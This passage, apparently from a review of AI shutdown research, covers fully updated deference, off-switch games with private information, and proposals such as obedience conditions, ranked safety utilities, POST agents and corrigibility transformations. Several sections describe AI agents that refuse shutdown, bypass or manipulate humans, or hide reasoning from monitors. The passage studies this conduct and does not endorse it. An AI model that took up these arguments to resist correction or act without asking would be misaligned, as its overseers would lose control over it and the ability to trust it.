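In the 100-round game, the robot refused to shut down because it still had other actions to try. In *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky considered an AI that would refuse because it could still learn what people want.

An AI initially considers three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, equally likely to be right. No outcome is good by all three. The AI believes people know which function is right, in the sense that whatever they do when left to themselves will score fairly well by it. The AI starts to pursue U₁, and its programmers reach for the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ at 50% each.

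Suppose the AI achieves 10 by pursuing the right function and 0 by pursuing a wrong one. The best compromise between U₂ and U₃ scores 5.5 under either function, and people would achieve 6 without the AI.

| The AI's option | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| keep pursuing U₁ | 0 |
| switch to U₂, or to U₃ | 5 |
| pursue the best compromise | 5.5 |
| shut down and leave the matter to people | 6 |
| stay on, find out which function is right, then pursue it | up to 10 |

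If the AI had only the first four options, it would shut down even though it can achieve much more than people can, because they know what to aim for and it does not. According to Arbital, this requires candidate goals that are hard to satisfy together. If people might want either paperclips or staples, a universe filled half with each would probably be better than anything they would do themselves. A realistic prior contains far more possible goals, which makes compromise harder and shutdown more attractive.

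The last option removes this incentive. Even if the AI expected to identify the right function only 70% of the time, staying on would be worth 7. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. An AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown even before it has learned anything.

Arbital argues that if designers made the AI believe it couldn't find out which function is right, they would also remove its reason to shut down. The AI expects people to do well without it because their behaviour depends on which function is right, so observing that behaviour would reveal the function. If people would do the same thing in either case, and do well by both functions, the AI could probably find something that did even better by both. If no evidence could ever settle the question, the AI would average the remaining candidates and pursue the average like a fixed goal.

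### Does a robot that has finished learning need correction?

People want an off switch in case a robot that learns their values learns the wrong ones. Arbital accepts that they wouldn't need one if designers could write a prior that reliably led from the available evidence to people's true values. Designers could then let the AI improve itself at any speed. But an AI whose prior will eventually lead it to the wrong utility function has the same reason to resist shutdown as one that started with that function. It also has a reason to stop anyone from correcting its prior.

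Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. While the AI is unsure of the colour, people might persuade it that they would produce more of the right colour if they stopped it. But the AI can ask them what the colour is, and once they answer "red", it no longer has any reason to let them stop it.

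In an exchange with Yudkowsky that the article reports, Russell objected that the example puts the error into the prior. The AI gives probability zero to everything except paperclips in three colours, whereas a sensible prior would start out weak and would not rule out the truth. He also thought the prior does not have to be perfect. If it led to a slightly wrong utility function, but people still got 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably be far better off than without the AI.

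Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops learning when it expects no more evidence worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks that, under any learning rule people can currently state, the average of the AI's remaining hypotheses would still be far from human values, and that maximising this average would destroy everything people care about. Russell's 99.9% describes how much value people end up with, so it assumes that a small error in the utility function causes only a small loss when a powerful AI maximises that function. Yudkowsky denies this. According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

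Russell also argued that the off-switch theorem covers the decision to stay on, because "do nothing and keep observing" is an action like any other. If doing nothing might cause harm, for instance because the robot is blocking a railway line, and the robot is unsure whether people would allow it, the robot should ask. Russell saw no problem with doing nothing when it is certain to be harmless.

This reply is somewhat persuasive in the example with U₂ and U₃. A rational human who knew that the AI would find the right function and achieve 10 would not shut it down to get 6. If she pressed the button anyway, the AI should infer that its plan was worth less than 6 to her. An AI that stays on must therefore think she is mistaken about the plan, perhaps because she doesn't know that it is about to change course. But if none of its candidate functions makes the plan worth less than 6, it can only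 explain the order as a mistake. Carey's robot with the sign error also treated every shutdown order as a mistake.

Fully updated deference thus arises only if the AI can keep learning after it refuses to shut down and trusts its own judgement of its plans more than people's. A very capable AI would probably meet both conditions. Its refusal harms people only if its prior is also wrong, but becoming more capable would not help it find that error, because the prior determines what it counts as evidence of a mistake. A defender of assistance games can answer that an AI with a lot left to learn still gains by consulting people, and that researchers may be able to improve the prior before the AI runs out of things to learn. This is a reason to use assistance games for some time, under supervision, but not to rely on them to make an AI accept shutdown. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, adds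 that an agent sure of its goal may still value being overruled if it doubts its competence to pursue it.

Arbital suggests that a solution would need an AI that believes its reasoning about its goal will go wrong, even after it has allowed for this. The AI would also have to treat people's attempts to shut it down as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. The article compares this to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which a near-perfect predictor tells someone that they will die in whichever of two cities they choose. It offers the comparison as a direction for research and does not construct such an AI.

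### When the robot has private information

In the off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the robot's action is worth to her. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. Their game has four steps:

1. Chance picks a state S from a prior that both players know.
2. The human and the robot each receive a private observation, whose probabilities depend on S.
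3. The robot and the human choose between the same moves as in the original game.
4. Both players receive u_a(S) if the action happens and u_o(S) if it does not.

Garber and colleagues assume that the human is perfectly rational, that there is no penalty for asking her, and that both players know the rules. They look for the optimal pair of policies, meaning the pair with the highest expected payoff.

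In the main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant has a piece of code and knows whether it is legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. The human can't see which type it is. All four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

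| Human's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide from her version alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1, and no pair of policies in which the assistant always waits can do better.

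Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only for modern code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, because she no longer blocks legacy code on version 1.0, where it works. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal pair of policies. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time, although it shares her goal and has no false beliefs.

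Theorem 1 does not apply here because the human's decision no longer gives the payoff max(U, 0). She would choose correctly if she knew the type of code, but she can't find out if the assistant always waits. If it waits only with modern code, she can infer the type from being asked. Deferring can therefore inform her only if the assistant sometimes doesn't defer.

The human gains 0.75 from this arrangement, so it is not obvious that she should object. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff function in such a game may leave out some of what people want. The assistant would then give up human oversight to maximise something slightly different from what people prefer.

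### Two limiting cases

If the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, the robot can always defer without lowering the expected payoff. If the robot knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never has to defer. Both results hold even when neither player knows the whole state. Garber and colleagues call a player's observations redundant if they give no further information about the state S once the other player's observations are known.

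The proof of the first case is simplest if the human can work out exactly what the robot observed. Given any optimal pair of policies, she can then calculate what the robot would have done and how she would have responded, and bring about the same result herself whenever the robot waits. The human and robot therefore do just as well if the robot always waits.

When the robot's observation is a noisy version of the human's, we can compare the game with a second one in which the robot sees exactly what she sees. The extra information can't lower the best possible payoff, and by the argument above, the two can reach that payoff in the second game with the robot always waiting. A robot that always waits doesn't use its observation, so the same policies earn the same payoff in the original game and must be optimal there too.

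The original off-switch game is an example of this case, because the human knows the value of U and the robot has only the prior. A fully updated robot is an example of the opposite case, because it has learned everything that the human's decision could reveal and can make the decision by itself. If the two know exactly the same things, waiting for her decision is just as good as bypassing her, so the result doesn't imply that the robot must bypass her.

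### How a better-informed human can get less deference

Between these extremes, a robot does not always defer more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues found a counterexample by adding a version 1.1 to the file game. The three versions are equally likely, as are two types of code, A and B.

| Human's version | Code A | Code B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

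Suppose first that the human sees only the first digit of her version. If the digit is 1, running either type of code loses value on average, so she should always refuse. If it is 2, she should always approve. The assistant can do no better than wait with both types of code, which gives an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If she can see the full version number, she also approves version 1.1, which gains 3 when the code is of type B. She must still refuse 1.0 to avoid the loss of 5. But with code A, refusing 1.0 gives up a gain of 1, and 1.1 loses 2 whether or not the assistant asks her, because she approves it. The assistant therefore does best to run code A at once and wait only with code B, for an expected payoff of (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6, or about 1.33. Giving the human more information has halved how often the assistant asks her.

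The assistant has little reason to bypass the human in this example. If designers forced it to wait every time, the expected payoff would be 7/6, or about 1.17. This is less than the optimum but more than she got when she knew less and the assistant always waited, so the extra information still helps her even if she insists on being asked.

Limiting what the robot can see may not help either. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, which is always worthwhile for a novice but can be harmful for an expert. An assistant that can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs asks first when there are few or some, and acts without asking when there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, because asking in both of the other cases would lose more than acting in both.

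New information lets the players tell apart situations they previously had to treat alike. The payoffs determine which decisions the robot should then leave to the human, so the robot can end up deferring more or less than before. Garber and colleagues do not establish how often such payoffs occur in practice.

### Letting the two communicate

If the assistant in the first file game could send the human one message, without penalty, telling her which type of code it had, she could approve exactly the combinations that work. Always waiting for her decision would then give an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, more than the 1.75 the assistant gets by sometimes bypassing her, so it would defer to her again.

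Garber and colleagues proved a general version. If the robot can communicate everything it observes, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always defers to the human. If instead the human can communicate everything she observes, there is an optimal pair in which the robot never defers. More communication also never lowers the best possible payoff.

But partial communication can reduce deference. In one example, the robot makes one of three observations, two of which each have a small probability p. With no messages, it always defers. With two possible messages, it tells the human which of the two rare observations it has made, and acts without deferring when it makes the common one. It then defers with probability 2p, which can be arbitrarily small. With a third message, it can report every observation, and it always defers again.

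The printed example contains a tie. With two messages, the robot can always wait, using one message for a rare observation and the other for the remaining two, and get 39/4, the same payoff as from bypassing the human. Raising one of the payoffs from 1/(1 − 2p) to 1.5/(1 − 2p) makes bypassing the human the better choice, so the result stands. Garber and colleagues also show that the robot may defer less when the human can send fewer messages.

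These results assume that the human draws the right conclusions from being asked. Garber and colleagues also considered a human who ignores what she could learn from being asked, like the operator in Tong's warehouse. The robot can still bypass her, and giving her more information can still make it defer less. More information can even lower the payoff, so a robot may gain by keeping such a human less informed.

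This failure can happen without anyone making a mistake if the human and the robot each know something the other doesn't, which is normal when people work with machines. The natural defence is to have the robot report what it knows before it asks. That is easy when the missing fact is a type of code, but much harder when the robot's information comes from thousands of documents or sensors, because the human would also have to understand the report.

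### A robot that does not value learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared deference to gathering free information, which never has negative expected value. I. J. Good proved a version of this principle in 1967. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the proof assumes the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will conditionalise, that is, update its probabilities on new evidence by the standard rule.

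Designers might prefer an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility. It could give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or use a range of probabilities when there is too little evidence for a single number. Both kinds of agent sometimes refuse free information. A risk-averse agent, for example, may give so much weight to the chance of being misled that it declines to look at the evidence.

An agent can also doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact and approximate conditionalisation are both NP-hard, so no known method can do either efficiently in general. An advanced AI would probably also realise that its hardware or software might fail. Neth cites his own earlier result that any chance of failing to conditionalise creates some situation in which maximising expected utility requires rejecting free information.

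Theorem 1 holds despite these objections because its proof requires weaker assumptions than Good's theorem does. If a rational human decides and her decision takes effect automatically, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives for every possible value of U. A robot that cares most about the worst case therefore has no reason to avoid deferring. A robot that doubts its own updating has no reason to either, since it doesn't have to process her decision. Neth notes in a footnote that the value of learning matters when the robot hears the human's decision and then chooses for itself. If the robot is bound by her decision, its attitude to risk matters only if she might be wrong.

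Even then, risk aversion can strengthen deference. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, one theory that allows for risk aversion, starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. This is ordinary expected utility if r(p) = p, while r(p) = p² gives uncertain improvements less weight.

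Take the action worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and use r(p) = p². Acting at once is worth −20 + 0.9² × 30 = 4.3. If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring leads to −20 with probability 0.01, to 0 with probability 0.18 and to +10 with probability 0.81. It is worth

−20 + 0.99² × 20 + 0.81² × 10 ≈ 6.2.

The risk-averse robot defers. It would keep deferring up to an error rate of about 21%, compared with 18% for a robot that maximises expected utility, because it places more value on the protection the human provides against the loss of 20.

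The effect reverses if the two outcomes are equally likely. The robot's best alternative to asking is then to switch itself off, and the risk of a wrong approval matters more. The highest human error rate at which the robot still asks falls from 33% to about 10%. But a robot that refuses to ask in this case shuts down, which is a much safer failure than acting without permission.

### A robot that may misread people

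Neth's second argument keeps all of Good's assumptions but drops another assumption, that the robot is certain to learn the human's actual preferences. Even if the human is perfectly rational, the robot may mishear her over a noisy line. She may also lie, for strategic reasons or out of politeness, or deceive herself about what she wants.

In his example, an assistant called Rob is thinking of booking a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks, and her answer always reflects her preferences, she approves 90% of the time. The bookings she approves are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5.

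Now suppose that the answer is misleading with probability ε, whichever way she feels. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Rob should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%, just as it should if Alice made mistakes that often.

The example also shows that deferring to Alice's answer is different from learning from it. With ε at 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. If Rob could hear her answer and then decide for itself, its expected payoff would still be 40, because it would book the hotel regardless of her answer. Even after a refusal, Rob would think there was a 16% chance that she wanted the hotel, and her possible gain would be large enough to outweigh the more likely loss. Good's theorem guarantees only that Rob is willing to listen, whereas deferring also requires it to give up the option of ignoring what it hears.

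Designers could try to make robots assume that people never send misleading signals. Neth doubts that this would work, because a robot needs an accurate picture of human psychology to be useful at many tasks, such as negotiating.

A defender of the approach can say that Rob is right not to ask, since asking would make Alice worse off on average. Neth accepts this if Rob has a reasonable prior. But the approach was meant to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over preferences may be just as hard. When signals can mislead, whether the robot lets people switch it off depends on that prior.

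He also argues that rare failures matter because some actions are irreversible. He borrows Russell's example of a robot whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. The robot goes ahead without asking if it is confident enough that people would approve and unsure enough whether it would understand their answer.

The stakes can also favour deference if the robot recognises them. A robot that is 99% sure of gaining 10 and sees a 1% chance of losing 20 will defer only if the error rate is below about 2%. If the possible loss is 1,000, it will defer at error rates up to nearly 50%, and above that rate it would switch itself off rather than act. A robot that gives a realistic probability to a disaster therefore has a strong reason to ask, even if it often misreads the answer. The orange sky is a danger mainly if the robot's prior understates how much people would mind.

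Neth sees a dilemma for any attempt to prove that an AI will be beneficial. Strong assumptions about how the AI reasons allow strong guarantees but may not hold for real systems, while weaker assumptions cover more systems but guarantee less. He leaves open whether some set of assumptions could avoid both problems. He considers his arguments compatible with teaching AI systems people's preferences gradually instead of fixing a reward function in advance.

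## Third view: do not rest shutdown on uncertainty about preferences

An agent that obeys only because it is unsure of its goal may stop obeying when it becomes more certain, when it thinks the human errs too often, or when its beliefs are wrong. Some researchers conclude that designers should make the agent willing to shut down whether or not it is uncertain. Carey's small verified module, which could override the rest of the system, was one version of this idea. Later proposals change what the whole agent aims at, so that it has less reason to work around such a module.

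### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) start from a chatbot that learns to keep people talking for as long as possible. Some users enjoy the conversation and others would be better off without it. The chatbot could steer the conversation so that nobody asks it to stop, or open a new window after a user closes the old one. People control it only if it follows their instructions and doesn't corrupt them.

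Their model drops two assumptions of the off-switch game. The human may decide in any way when to stop the agent, so she need not be rational or even noisily rational, and the agent need not share her goal. Taking 0 as a neutral level of utility for her, they call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and any subagents it has built shut down with probability 1.
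- Vigilance: the agent makes sure that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, stopping would be better for her on average than continuing. She may also request it more often than that.
- Caution: shutting down would give her an expected utility of at least 0. This excludes an agent that takes over a hospital's power supply so that nobody dares to switch it off.

The human's expected utility from such an agent is never negative (Proposition 6):

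1. Whenever she can tell that continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks the agent to stop, and it does.
2. In every other situation, the outcome is on average at least as good for her as stopping.
3. Overall, she does at least as well as if the agent always stopped, and caution makes that worth at least 0.

In the +10/−20 example, suppose the human stops every bad action but also 30% of the good ones. An obedient robot earns her 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3 on average. The robot in the off-switch game would bypass her and earn her 7. If the robot's beliefs are right, obedience leaves her 0.7 worse off. But if the probability of the bad outcome were actually 60%, bypassing her would lose her 8 on average, while obedience would still earn her 2.8.

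An agent can also stop at the right times without obeying. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates users into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite of what they say. The chatbot stops whenever it should, a property they call shutdown alignment, but a user who came to care only about being obeyed would be better off without it. They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if people do at least as well with it as they would by shutting it down, even after any change in their values and behaviour that leaves them vigilant (Theorem 14).

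Uncertainty still matters in this account. Suppose an agent is cautious, controls its own shutdown, does not always shut down, and can never rule out that a request is justified. Such an agent can be shutdown aligned only if it obeys the requests people actually make (Theorem 10). This helps explain why assistance games sometimes produce obedient agents, but these conditions often don't hold.

Carey and Everitt found that none of the earlier methods guarantees all three conditions without strong assumptions. One of these methods is causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016. It has the agent prepare both for a shutdown request and for its absence, while ignoring its own influence on which occurs. Unlike a utility-indifferent agent, a causally indifferent agent would avoid building helpers that ignore the button, but it has no incentive to keep people properly informed.

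Carey and Everitt's method is to maximise any reward function subject to the three conditions. This works by definition if some policy satisfies them, but vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that designers who had that function could give it to the agent directly. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the human, or penalties for irreversible effects. Obedience does not depend on anyone's values, but designers still have to define shutdown, which is hard for a system that runs a power grid or has handed its work to other systems.

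### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, puts the priority of deference into the agent's utility function. The setting is the partially observable off-switch game, except that the assistant can also send messages. Its utility is a weighted sum of five components:

| Component | Score |
| --- | --- |
| U₁, deference | 1 for waiting for the human, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
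| U₂, switch access | 0 if the action leaves the chance that the switch works unchanged, otherwise negative |
| U₃, truthfulness | 1 if every statement it makes is true, otherwise −1 |
| U₄, low impact | 0 if the action leaves a set of other goals as achievable as before, otherwise negative |
| U₅, task | the ordinary payoff, between −B and B |

The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease, and the gaps between them must satisfy

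α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅ and α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|,

where |c|, which is at most 1, sets how small an impact penalty still has to outweigh the task. Every optimal policy then waits for the human whenever it can, keeps the switch working, tells the truth, avoids side effects, and pursues the task only within those limits (Theorem 1).

Under this approach, the agent no longer weighs deference against what it expects to gain by acting. It waits no matter how often the human errs or what either of them knows. In the +10/−20 example, if the human errs 20% of the time, waiting earns 6.8, while acting without waiting earns 7. In the file game, the assistant waits with both types of code. U₃ does not require the assistant to tell the human which type it has, because silence counts as truthful. The task component does require it, because telling her raises the expected payoff from 1 to 2.

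Theorem 1 follows almost directly from the weights. The harder case is an agent whose designers have to estimate the components from data. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned utility over all possible histories, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the agent's plan falls short of the best one. The probability that the agent fails to wait, lies or causes a side effect is then at most

C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), with C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃ (Theorem 2).

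The Δs are safety margins, which measure by how much the weights exceed the three limits above.

Suppose the weights are 400, 300, 200, 100 and 1, B is 20 and |c| is 1. The margins are then 260, 260 and 60, so C is about 0.024. To keep the probability of failure below 1%, even with a perfect planner, the learned utility can never be off by more than about 0.1, on a scale where waiting scores 800 more than acting. The abstract describes the guarantee in terms of mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error. A learned component can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in a rare situation, such as an emergency in which someone reaches for the switch.

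Theorem 3 extends the bound to T rounds and to agents that create copies of themselves, provided that the copies inherit the same five components. Its conditions are very restrictive. Each margin has to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The smallest margin is always less than M/5, so γ must be below 1/11, whereas the box-sorting robot had a γ of 0.9. The bound also multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1), which for ten rounds is more than 2.5 billion when γ is that low. The theorem guarantees that the human benefits only if the task is worth its maximum, B, in every history and there is no error. The design might still work over many rounds, but Theorem 3 gives little reason to expect it.

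Nayebi also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate these rules. Checking for violations within a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi called the framework "implementable" in the 2025 version of the paper. In the version published in 2026, Nayebi says that the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models.

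### Indifference to how long the agent runs

Thornley proved in 2024 that, under some standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore drops the assumption that an agent can rank any two outcomes. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. A POST agent has no preference between a shorter trajectory and a longer one.

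Thornley proved that POST, together with other conditions, makes an agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is. Suppose the box-sorting robot can use one step to damage the wire, which makes shutdown less likely at every later step. An ordinary robot may do this to get a longer run. A POST agent evaluates the choice separately for each run length, such as 5 steps or 50. At every length, damaging the wire means sorting one box fewer, so the agent leaves the wire alone.

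To train such agents, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used a reward called DReST. An agent plays the same small gridworld repeatedly, collecting coins, and can change how long each run lasts. DReST reduces the reward when the agent keeps choosing the same length, so it learns to vary the length at random and to collect as many coins as it can within each one. They measure two properties:

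- Neutrality is −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), where Pr(l) is the probability of a run of length l. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if both are equally likely and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one.
- Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects in runs of each length with the most it could collect in that length, and averages the ratios using the agent's own probabilities.

The gridworld agents learned to score well on both, which Thornley and colleagues call "some initial evidence" that the method could work for advanced agents. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained larger neural networks and tested them on gridworlds they had not seen. Compared with ordinary training, usefulness was 11% higher for PPO and 18% higher for A2C. They also applied DReST to two language models, where it cut the average probability of paying to influence the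 time of shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 in one and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other. In theory, a fully neutral agent would not pay at all.

An agent can score high on usefulness and still incur a large loss. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 3. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run and gets 3, while a neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 2, yet both have a usefulness of 1. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls this kind of loss a safety tax and points out that it has no upper limit, because the long run could offer any number of coins. He adds that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

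Ignoring probabilities causes another problem. A POST agent with a 99.9% chance of shutting down in the next minute still gives full weight to the 0.1% chance that it stays on. It might keep a furnace burning for work it will almost certainly never do, much as an interruptible robot might start a delicate job at 1:55. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) argues that the approach therefore falls short of corrigibility.

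### Rewarding an agent for accepting updates

Hudson proposes a way to convert almost any goal into one that lets people change it. Shutdown counts as one such change, or update. The off-switch game requires a robot that already tries to maximise the human's utility, and this method drops that requirement. It has three steps:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse any update that arrives through the official channel. It then has no reason to make a detour to prevent one.
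2. Reward each action with the total that the agent predicts it would earn under the original goal if it refused all updates. Pay this reward whether it refuses or accepts, and have the agent care only about the reward for its current action.
3. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

Take the earlier example of the off-switch grid, where a detour over a button prevents interruptions. With δ at 1, the values are:

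| Robot's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| direct route, refuse shutdown | 40 | 40 |
| direct route, accept shutdown | −30 | 41 |
| detour, refuse shutdown | 36 | 36 |
| detour, accept shutdown | 36 | 37 |

The robot now takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. Hudson proved that the new goal is corrigible, meaning that the prospect of official updates never changes which actions are best, and that it performs as well as the original until the first update signal (Theorem 3.1). The proof assumes that the original goal does not include its own preservation as an end in itself. The performance result also assumes that an action has the same effects whichever of the two goals the agent has.

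In gridworld experiments, standard training produced agents that resisted updates, and the transformation produced agents that accepted them. A prompt-only version greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down.

Hudson notes that the method discourages interference with the channel only if interference leaves the agent worse off. In Carey's game, if the detour around the button leaves the faulty robot worse off by 0.01, the transformed robot goes past the button and accepts the shutdown. If the detour leaves it better off by even 0.01, the robot takes the detour and the human loses 50 again. Utility indifference gave the same results, and neither method gives the agent a reason to protect a switch that is in its way.

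### Keeping uncertainty and adding a ranking

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) defend the assistance game but change how it represents preferences. They keep the robot's uncertainty about the human's utility, but argue that some of the human's apparent errors may come from how designers question her.

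Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Suppose one answer is more accurate and the other kinder, and an annotator can't say which is better overall. If she has to choose anyway, she may choose differently on different days. A robot that assumes she can rank everything will treat these reversals as mistakes, which gives it less reason to defer to her. Letting her answer "neither" removes this source of apparent error.

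Benavoli and colleagues do not rely on uncertainty alone for shutdown. Adding a fixed value for being off would fail as the fixed shutdown reward did for the box-sorting robot. They therefore make the value depend on what the human has said, and rank compliance with a shutdown instruction above every possible gain from the task. Utilities with this ranking are called non-Archimedean because no amount of the lesser good adds up to the greater one.

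Nayebi gets a similar effect from finite weights, but only by assuming that the task is never worth more than B. A strict ranking doesn't need this assumption, but taken literally, it means that a one-in-a-billion chance of evading an instruction outweighs any amount of useful work, so the agent might do little except reduce such chances.

### Is the problem as hard as it seems?

Thorstad questions whether designers need such strong measures. He considers only what he calls the catastrophic shutdown problem. Solving it requires an agent that shuts down on request when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, does not try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that resists being switched off halfway through sorting boxes could still meet these requirements, as could one that encourages people to stop it before it causes a catastrophe.

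Thorstad argues that nobody has shown this narrower problem to be difficult. Self-preservation helps with many goals, but an agent may also have goals, such as human welfare, that would suffer in a catastrophe. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the street but drops it when told to. An urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing may be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent to defying them.

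Thorstad also examines a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramár about agents in situations they never met in training. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that led to the best behaviour on the training data. If the agent discounts the future little enough, then for each such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping two rewards gives another that favours staying on. The chance of shutdown is therefore at most one half and falls as the number of alternatives grows. Thorstad replies that trained systems generalise, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because none appeared in training.

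Thorstad's reply to Thornley partly relies on the reasoning behind the off-switch game, so it has the same weakness. Carey's faulty robot also receives a clear request but treats it as a mistake. Thorstad thinks anyone who expects this in a catastrophe has to explain why an agent would be so badly confused about what people want. He makes a fair case that the existing theorems do not prove the narrower problem hard, though they do not prove it easy either. A designer who can't rule out such confusion still has reason to accept some safety tax.

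### Where the errors go

These proposals would help with the sign error in Carey's basic shutdown game. An agent with Nayebi's components would wait for the human despite expecting 54 from the risky path, and one with Hudson's transformed goal would accept the order to stop. Both would avoid the main weakness of relying on uncertainty, which is that an error in the task automatically disables the off switch. But each proposal adds something new that designers can get wrong.

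| Proposal | What has to be right | Does it depend on what people value? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carey and Everitt, obedience | the definition of shutdown | no |
| Carey and Everitt, vigilance and caution | estimates of when stopping is better for the human | yes |
| Nayebi | the four safety components, in every situation | mostly not |
| Thornley | the agent's indifference to length, outside training as well | no |
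| Hudson | the official channel, the cost of avoiding it and the agent's predictions | no |
| Benavoli and colleagues | recognition of a shutdown instruction and its place in the ranking | mostly not |

Nayebi's own paper contains an example of such an error. The 2025 version defines the switch as working if the human's order leads to one of a set of "off" states, but it counts any state that follows her order as "off". By this definition, even a disconnected switch works, so U₂, the agent's second-highest priority, can never register any damage. An agent built to this definition would follow U₂ perfectly while ignoring a broken switch. The 2026 version corrects the error by defining the "off" states as those in which the agent is actually off.

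Nayebi acknowledges that the remaining risk shifts to the coverage of the training data and the quality of evaluation. This can still be progress, because it is much easier to test whether a switch works than whether a robot has understood human values. Hudson's method carries a particular risk, because designers have to give the agent a working way to refuse updates before they know whether training has taught it to accept them.

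An obedient agent is also of little use if nobody knows when to stop it. Nayebi assumes a vigilant human when proving that people benefit, and Hudson relies on the original goal to keep people informed. Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure vigilance, but they could not define vigilance without the human's true utility function.

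## Whether the theorems describe today's AI agents

Most AI agents now in use are language models that a surrounding program connects to tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. They differ greatly from the agents in the theorems. Orseau and Armstrong's Q-learner keeps a table of values, and the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper calculates with explicit probabilities about what a human wants. Whether either result applies to language models depends on how developers train them.

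### How developers train language-model agents

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, often with policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE and PPO. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the whole attempt, and the method makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely. In its simplest form, the method moves the model's parameters in the direction

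R × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ),

where R is the score, aₜ is what the model wrote at step t, hₜ is everything that came before it, and ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction that raises the probability of aₜ fastest.

Langlois and Everitt did not work out which objective policy-gradient methods satisfy when something modifies an agent's actions, so placing language models in their classification is an inference. Reward maximisation seems the closest match. If a stop arrives as a message, it becomes part of the history hₜ, and the average update follows the gradient of the reward the agent actually collects, including the effects of interruptions. This would not hold if the interruptions depended on the model's internal probabilities, as in the lever experiment, but ordinary stop requests do not.

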